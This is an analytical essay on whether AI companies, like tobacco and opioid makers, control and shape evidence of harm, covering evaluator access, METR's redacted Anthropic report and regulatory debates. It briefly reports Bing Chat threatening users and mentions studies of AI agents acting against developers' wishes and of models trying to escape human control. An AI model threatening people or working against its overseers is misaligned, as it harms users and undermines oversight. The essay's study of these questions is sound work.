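A company also has some control over evidence because it employs the people who produce it. In December 2025, *WIRED* reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left in recent months, and that people close to the team thought the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms. One of those who left, the economist Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team faced a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate.

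OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied in a message to staff that the company should publish research on hard subjects and also build solutions, because it was itself putting AI into the world. A spokesman said that OpenAI had hired its first chief economist and expanded its economic research.

The case is hard to judge because both accounts could be true. A company can publish more economics research than before and still withhold the papers it dislikes, which would be biased production. But much of the report relied on anonymous sources, and outsiders can't tell whether the selection was biased without seeing the unpublished drafts.

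In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026). The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

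OpenAI could be right about its rules even if the researchers are also right about the effect. Any company with secrets needs rules about who may pass them on, but an outside evaluator needs employees who will explain the numbers. Employees who think that explaining too much could get them fired will explain less, even if nobody intended this. The three researchers wrote that they feared their colleagues had become less willing to disagree openly about safety, but nobody outside OpenAI can check that either, at least for now.

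### Who decides what evaluators publish

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders much better access, proposing to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for the arrangement.

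In private negotiations, however, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies did so because they worried about trade secrets, including the risk that evaluators might carry them to a rival. One idea was to have company staff watch the evaluators at work, and another was to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

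According to the sources in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its work. It said evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, while it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators until they knew its models better. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It said it normally removed confidential details and that evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts.

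The talks are weaker evidence than the final terms would be, because the sources are anonymous and negotiators often open with demands they expect to drop. But the negotiators were arguing about a real difficulty. A person with experience of such dealings told Reuters that the information a company regards as its crucial property can overlap with the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. A company's training method, for example, might be worth billions to a competitor and also be the best evidence of what the model will do next.

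Paying evaluators is a further problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic pays the first embedded evaluator it named, Accenture's AI business Faculty. According to Stan's outlet, Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that this isn't how it should work.

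### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes one such arrangement in detail. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. If models do more and more of the work of building their successors, each generation could arrive sooner than the last, leaving people less time to check it.

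METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, their effort was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year's work for one person. They held about fifteen interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it had access to: measures of several stages of training, the computing power used in each, the scores of unreleased models, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. METR called this access unprecedented.

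Anthropic could still decline individual requests. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models, so it relied on records and on what people told it. METR took no payment, but it received free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence was a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. The figures below, which Bot Mutiny reports, compare the recent rate of improvement with the earlier one:

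| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main analysis of the AECI scores | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing them | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as before, that would mean it would be improving them at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but it was very unsure about the 80 percent. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa writes that in informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster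 at their own work. METR gave this little weight, which was sensible because programmers in its 2025 trial had badly misjudged their own speed. Even if staff can set up experiments 12 times faster, they may still have to wait for computers to run them.

Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that ability had jumped once, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. That argument is much harder to maintain when the company's unreleased models are included.

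### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in training methods), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

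A reader who has only the public AECI scores could reasonably think that the pace of progress had barely increased or that it had nearly tripled. METR settled on about a twofold increase, partly because of evidence that readers can't see. METR was able to share its main conclusions freely, so there is no sign that Anthropic suppressed them. But readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR itself thinks is ideal.

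METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. Publishing everything would not have ended the argument, but this ambiguity is a reason for more people to see the evidence. Even if they disagreed about it, one of them might notice something that a small team of evaluators had missed.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy on scaling up models, said on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and admitted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

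The reason is plausible. A list of the training shortcuts that work best would help a competitor, and a company that wants the whole industry to slow down has grounds not to speed up its rivals. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead, or to avoid awkward questions, would have made many of the same redactions. Readers can't tell from the redactions which motive was behind them, and METR can't publicly dispute a particular redaction without revealing what was removed.

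METR disclosed some other weaknesses. Anthropic had agreed to a check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but stopped it before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It takes no money from Anthropic, but it needs access from companies to do its evaluations.

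### Two versions of the August report

METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In the risk report it published in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes the private version, which METR had read. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

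METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence fairly stated Anthropic's best guess, and a company that expects its estimate to come down has some reason to stay on the low side of it. But the sentence left out the uncertainty. A reader would naturally have taken "not yet" to mean that Anthropic had measured the speed-up and found it clearly below two, when the company thought it might already have passed that point. This mattered somewhat in practice, because Anthropic's safety policy includes thresholds for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but called it plausible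 that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

An earlier review by METR (2026), in May, had found a different problem in the same part of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because other evidence had since appeared. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

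If 15 employees all say a model can't do some job and a sixteenth doesn't reply, counting the sixteenth as a "no" changes the result very little. At the usual 95 percent confidence, up to about 18 percent of all staff could think the model can do the job if 15 out of 15 say no, and up to about 17 percent if 16 out of 16 do. The small sample is the bigger weakness. METR also criticised that, along with the wording of the questions, and Anthropic prepared changes to the report in response.

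Redaction on the November scale is not inevitable. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. All four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But findings about whether agents might misbehave are probably less useful to a competitor than an account of what makes research go faster.

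### A request from Parliament

On 27 November Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. On 4 December the company refused to supply the unredacted report or the missing information. Replying for Anthropic in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said the material was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White said Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, accepted that the redactions made them hard for others to verify, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

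Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but said this was no reason to withhold it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

Byrne's distinction is a good one, because Anthropic's stated reason is about competitors, and a confidential copy for a committee would not give them the information unless somebody leaked it. Every additional reader makes a leak more likely, so the company could still object. But it would then have to argue that members of Parliament can't be trusted to keep the information confidential, which is a different argument from the one in White's letter. In the United States, Mowshowitz has endorsed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would take the decision away from the company.

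### Outside auditors by the end of the year

The US government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The White House announced this on 3 December, adding a deadline to an accord the companies had signed in September.

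One can defend the arrangement by comparing it to financial auditing. Companies choose and pay their own accountants, and shareholders read the accountant's opinion without seeing every invoice. Despite some famous failures, this works tolerably well because the law sets out what the accountant must check and the methods for checking it are settled, so two accountants with the same books should arrive at much the same profit.

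*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing and verifying is premature, because AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that somebody could cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. If she is right, outside researchers need to see the evidence to develop those methods, and an auditor's private opinion is a poor substitute. The minimum standards for the six companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

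## Does the comparison hold for AI?

People who compare AI developers with cigarette companies are usually relying on four premises:

1. AI developers hold much of the decisive evidence about their systems.
2. They gain or lose by what other people conclude from it.
3. Industries in that position have withheld or distorted evidence.
4. Governments wait for evidence before they act.

If all four are true, governments may act late on harms from AI.

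The claims about control and money are true, although outsiders can test released models. The makers of cigarettes and OxyContin did distort evidence. But expecting the same of AI developers is a shaky inference, since people study those companies because they behaved badly. Nobody has counted how many industries have had both control of the evidence and a motive to distort it. If ten of them distorted it, that would be half of twenty industries but only 5 percent of two hundred.

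Guest (2026), in *We've been here before!*, sees no reason to assume that the AI industry is different, and recommends a European Environment Agency collection of cases in which people ignored early warnings. The collection is a good guide to how people come to ignore warnings, but it can't show how often they do, because the agency compiled it to illustrate the harm that neglecting precaution can cause.

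The premise about governments is only partly true. American officials proposed limits on lead in 1972 with few published studies to support them, and the European Union has already passed an AI law. So the argument gives outsiders a good reason to ask for access to the evidence, but it doesn't show that any developer is hiding a harm.

### Big Tobacco and Big Tech

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) made the comparison in detail before chatbots were popular. It argues that cigarette companies funded universities for four purposes: to look socially responsible, to influence what universities did, to influence what scientists studied, and to find sympathetic academics. It then looks for signs of the same effects in large technology companies, including Google, Facebook and OpenAI.

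Their main evidence is a count of computer science professors at four leading universities who had received grants or awards from these companies. Many professors did not publish enough information to tell, so the last column below shows the lowest possible share, which assumes none of them had such funding, and the highest, which assumes all of them did.

| Professors | Funded by Big Tech, where known | Share | Possible range |
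|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 | 52% | 29–73% |
| Those working on AI | 48 of 83 | 58% | 36–74% |
| Those with a paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 | 58% | 39–71% |

When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs and support during graduate school, 32 of the 33 ethics authors with known histories had some tie, though this count includes internships. Professors who work on AI in general were just as likely to have company funding, so the table doesn't suggest that companies single out ethicists. It does show that a government looking for an expert with no ties would have had few to choose from.

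Abdalla and Abdalla are careful about what they claim. They call the analogy imperfect and do not accuse the companies of trying to distort research, because no lawsuit has produced the documents that would prove it. They also admit that they chose tobacco partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, which they hoped would make computer scientists take conflicts of interest seriously. It may well do so, but a gut reaction isn't evidence. (Mohamed Abdalla once interned at Google, so by the paper's own broad criterion he has a tie too, and it did not stop him from writing it.)

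Jones and Sunderland (2025), two campaigners for technology regulation, add in *How Silicon Valley Uses Big Tobacco, Pharma, and Oil Tactics* that technology companies have an advantage cigarette makers lacked, because they control the data that researchers need. This is a strong point, but their use of testimony by Tim Kendall, a former Facebook executive, is weaker. Kendall told Congress in 2020 that the company "took a page from Big Tobacco's playbook". They present this as an admission about politics and power, but according to Abdalla and Abdalla, he was talking about the design of the product.

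The closest match so far concerns social media. In October 2026 the philosopher Cailin O'Connor, one of the modellers of selective sharing, argued in *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco* that new court documents in a lawsuit over harm to children show Meta working hard to control the scientific story about its products. Meta also develops AI, but how it handled research on Facebook and Instagram is not evidence of how OpenAI or Anthropic handles its safety tests.

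### Twenty-seven patterns of corporate capture

Corporate capture happens when public bodies come to serve companies rather than the public. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 ways AI companies might bring this about, from lobbying and bribery to hyping their technology. They then looked for these patterns in 100 news articles. Twenty-five came from a private forum where researchers shared news, and 75 were Reuters articles on AI regulation published around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

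Two members of the team read each article separately and marked the patterns they saw. The final count was 249 instances, and 64 of the 75 Reuters articles contained at least one.

The two readers at first marked exactly the same patterns in only 21 of the 100 articles. They agreed on at least one pattern in another 44 and on nothing in the remaining 35. They settled their differences by discussion and dropped any instance they could not agree on. This is a legitimate method, but another team with the same list could easily reach a different total.

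The choice of articles also mattered a great deal. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the forum articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters ones, probably because researchers who worry about corporate influence share articles about lobbying. Neither figure measures how much lobbying took place, since reporters can't cover private meetings they don't know about.

The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* says that AI companies use techniques similar to those of Big Tobacco, Big Pharma and Big Oil. But Birhane and colleagues based their list of patterns partly on research into those three industries, so some resemblance was inevitable. They did not apply the list to an industry with a better reputation. If news about farming or solar power produced a similar count, the patterns would be common to business lobbying in general.

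Some of the patterns are not clearly wrong, either. The most common justification, found in 16 of the 100 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Some regulation does, and the team did not try to establish when the claim was true. The most common misconduct was disregard for existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. That disregard is serious but has little to do with disputing evidence of harm.

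Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure the extent of capture or its effect on any rule. Zeerak Talat, one of the team, said in Holyrood's *AI companies adopting playbook of ‘Big Tobacco and Big Pharma’* (2026) that they could not "draw a causal relationship" between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence, though Talat thought the attempts hinted at that loss. The list can help investigators decide what to look for, but it is weak evidence that AI companies manufacture doubt.

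### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Much of the argument about AI regulation is over how much evidence a government needs before it acts. In *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and sixteen colleagues argued that policymakers should have strong evidence of a risk before they adopt "highly committal policy". They feared that a major law passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good.

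When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill on advanced AI in 2024, he wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to estimates of the risk from human-level AI because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, would depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". Marginal risk is the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do without it, for instance with a search engine.

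These are sensible things to want. A government that acts on a guess can ban the wrong thing, as it might have done in 1925 by pushing refiners from lead towards benzene.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), which collects several of these statements, argues in response that some rules are needed to produce the evidence. It distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Regulators who know little about an ingredient may have reason to postpone a ban, but they also have reason to require the label.

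They propose 15 rules of the second kind. Developers would have to register their most advanced systems, report serious incidents, keep records of their own tests and let outsiders assess the risks. The law would also protect whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully enacted nine of the 15. The United States and Britain had each enacted one, which was to have a government institute for studying AI.

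Their case for mandatory records is particularly good. Lawyers warn companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw can help the other side in a lawsuit. A company that wants to avoid liability therefore has a reason not to write dangers down, and perhaps not to look for them. If every developer has to keep records, the company loses the advantage of not writing dangers down.

Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they describe the burden of registration as practically negligible. Paperwork is harder on a small company than on Google, and a report that nobody reads carefully can become a formality. But these problems are still much smaller than the harm from a mistaken ban.

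They also print three similar pleas for caution and ask readers to guess who made them. One comes from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from members of Congress who opposed the California AI bill in 2024, and one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change. The quiz shows that nobody can judge such a plea by its wording, so it can't establish that the members of Congress were wrong. By 1965 the Surgeon General had reviewed seven cohort studies of smoking, but in 2024 there was no comparable evidence on mass casualties from AI.

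Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the seventeen people who signed the 2024 statement had company ties that it did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. A later note said, without giving details, that several signatories had unlisted affiliations. Readers should have known about these ties, though the ties don't refute the argument.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The 2024 statement asked for a high standard of evidence only for highly committal policy, which would allow most of the 15 rules. Stanford HAI's *Top scholars call for evidence based approach to AI policy* describes a later paper in *Science* by Bommasani and others on how policymakers can add to the evidence now. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes a middle position, counting predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence alongside observed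 harms.

Another compromise is the if-then commitment, in which a company or government decides in advance what it will do if an AI model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, noted that the 2024 statement had proposed something very similar. Such a commitment would avoid a large fault in Robert Kehoe's 1925 promise, which didn't specify what would trigger action. But it depends on testing whether the model has the ability, and developers currently do most of that testing.

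### Companies that warn about their own product

The biggest difference from the older cases is that AI executives say publicly that their technology could be catastrophic, whereas cigarette companies spent decades telling customers there was no proof of harm. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement that named extinction as a risk of AI, and AI companies have asked for regulation.

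AI developers' public warnings count in their favour, but less than they seem to. A company can issue a general warning about AI without publishing test results for the model it is currently selling. It can also call for rules in principle while opposing them in practice. In August 2026 the watchdog Public Citizen accused AI companies of warning about cyberattacks after they had blocked regulation, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026). Even if the accusation is fair, the warnings may still be correct. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies also use their work on privacy, fairness and safety to influence the law.

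Some critics think AI executives' warnings are themselves the deception. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, contrasts these executives with the cigarette makers who met at the Plaza Hotel in 1953. The cigarette makers asked for more evidence of present harm, while AI executives draw attention to possible future harms. Kayser-Bril writes that even the nuclear industry always played down its catastrophic risks.

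Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause on new language models, and none of them paused. European politicians were then negotiating the AI Act, with present problems such as discrimination and deepfakes in mind. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction and moments later praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed. Some months afterwards she pushed to weaken the Act. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked than that they coordinated in a secret meeting.

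This would be manufactured fear, and it needs the same proof as manufactured doubt. Kayser-Bril shows that the warnings could serve the companies' interests, but not that executives would have made them regardless of the evidence. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 could explain why so many people started worrying at once. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) argues that ChatGPT may also have caused both the investment in AI and the talk of extinction that critics say attracts it. More money need not be a distraction either, since it could pay for work on both present and future harms. (Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a pause.) Some of the people giving the warnings also had little to gain. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering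 how this would affect the company.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants to test whether such warnings distract the public. People read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which worried them more than catastrophe did.

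The experiments are fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of the charge. But a legislature with time for only one bill has to choose between two concerns that a reader can hold at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that discusses these experiments, describes it as an open question whether warnings about extinction affect what governments work on, what research gets funded and what regulators pay attention to.

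A company could exaggerate distant dangers and deny present ones. Kayser-Bril reports that experts for Meta and YouTube argued in court in March 2026 that the evidence against the companies' products was too weak. Companies have a strong reason to dispute harms for which people can sue them now, and much less reason to dispute a disaster that hasn't happened. If AI developers are manufacturing doubt, evidence of it should therefore be easiest to find in lawsuits over chatbots. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that Florida has sued OpenAI and that Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, has settled claims. Courts have also refused to let chatbot makers use Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Cases that go to trial may make company files public, as the tobacco cases did, but settlements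 often keep them private.

Critics should also decide in advance what they would accept as honest conduct. If they treat reassuring statements as denial and alarming ones as distraction, nothing a company says can count in its favour. They could reasonably look for whether a company publishes bad test results for a model that is making money.

### Rivals, outside testers and secrets

Technology companies sometimes expose each other's faults. Abdalla and Abdalla mention that Oracle funded a group that investigated Google's payments to academics, and that Google responded by pointing out who had paid for the work. Small cigarette makers did the same with the frightening advertisements of the early 1950s. AI companies compete fiercely, but rivals have little reason to publicise a fault they share. If all the leading models have the same weakness, a developer that reveals it in a competitor's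 model invites people to test its own. Rivals also can't see each other's internal records.

Outside testers have no such reason to keep quiet, and anyone can test a released model. Soon after Microsoft launched the chatbot Bing Chat in February 2023, users found, without needing the company's permission, that it sometimes threatened them. But Casper and colleagues complain that the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on its causes, so other developers could not learn from Microsoft's mistakes. Outsiders can often show that a model misbehaves without being able to show why, or whether the next model will too.

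Developers also have a better excuse for secrecy than Ethyl or Purdue had, because a detailed account of how to get a model to help with a weapon could be dangerous. Casper and colleagues propose giving redacted records to the public and complete ones to the authorities, much like the confidential copy that Liam Byrne's committee requested from Anthropic. A company's excuse is more believable if it accepts such an arrangement.

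### Risks without a body of evidence

The most serious objection to the comparison is that AI developers are not denying settled evidence about the largest risks. The cigarette companies disputed studies of hundreds of thousands of people, but no one can do a similar study of whether civilisations survive building advanced AI. Some experts think losing control of AI is a serious danger, while others think it very unlikely, and most of these sceptics are probably honest.

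This is a good reason not to accuse AI companies of repeating the tobacco campaign. It's a poor reason to feel safe. There was no settled evidence against leaded gasoline in 1950 either, because hardly anyone outside the industry had looked. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times and exploded on its tenth launch. Nine successes are compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence, with a chance of disaster as high as

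1 − 0.05^(1/9) ≈ 28 percent

per flight. A short record without accidents is weak evidence of safety, and it is weaker still if each new model can do things that the last one could not.

A lack of evidence cannot count as evidence of danger, or every new technology would be judged dangerous. Whether a demand for proof delays action depends on who has to supply the proof and whether they can. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who turned against the industry, wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, since drug regulators routinely demand scientific proof from manufacturers.

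AI also has large benefits, unlike cigarettes, and Abdalla and Abdalla name this difference as a limit of their own analogy. Withdrawing an AI system means losing its benefits, so a government should want stronger evidence before it does so. But a product's benefits are a poor argument against measuring its harms. OxyContin relieved real pain, and patients still needed to know how often people became addicted.

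### The four cases side by side

| | Cigarettes | Leaded gasoline | OxyContin | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge of harm | Strong evidence in company files | Some private doubts in 1925, few data on the public | Purdue knew of misleading claims and withheld withdrawal data | Largely unknown, as few internal files are public |
| Monopoly of data | Weak: outsiders could study smokers | Strong until the 1960s, as almost nobody else had funding | Partial: Purdue held its trials, but others could have followed patients | Strong for unreleased models and usage logs, weak for released models |
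| Public denial | For decades | Confident claims of safety | Claims that addiction was rare | Mixed: warnings of catastrophe, but disputes over some present harms |
| Burden of proof | On critics | On critics | On Purdue before sale, but the regulator accepted weak evidence | Mostly on critics in the United States, partly on developers in the EU |
| Speed of change | Slow product, harm after decades | Slow product, harm hard to see | Harm within months or years | New models within months, harms of many kinds |

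AI models change quickly, which makes honest research harder in a way that it was not for tobacco, lead or opioids. Doll and Hill could study smokers for fifty years because people went on smoking much the same thing. If a developer releases a new model every six months and a careful study takes two years, the study describes a product four versions old. The developer can then truthfully reply that the current model is different. A company could use that reply to create doubt about every study, however bad the result, but it could also be a valid objection.

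AI most resembles leaded gasoline between 1926 and 1965. The makers control much of the research that could reveal a problem, critics usually have to prove harm, and the lack of proof is weak evidence of safety because few people are in a position to find it. The resemblance is far from complete, since AI developers face many more independent researchers than Ethyl did and often say that their product is dangerous. OxyContin is a closer match for harms to individual users, such as people who become attached to a chatbot, because these harms can appear within months and the company could measure them from its own records. Cigarettes are the weakest match, because no public documents yet show an AI developer privately accepting strong evidence of a serious harm while denying it in public for years.
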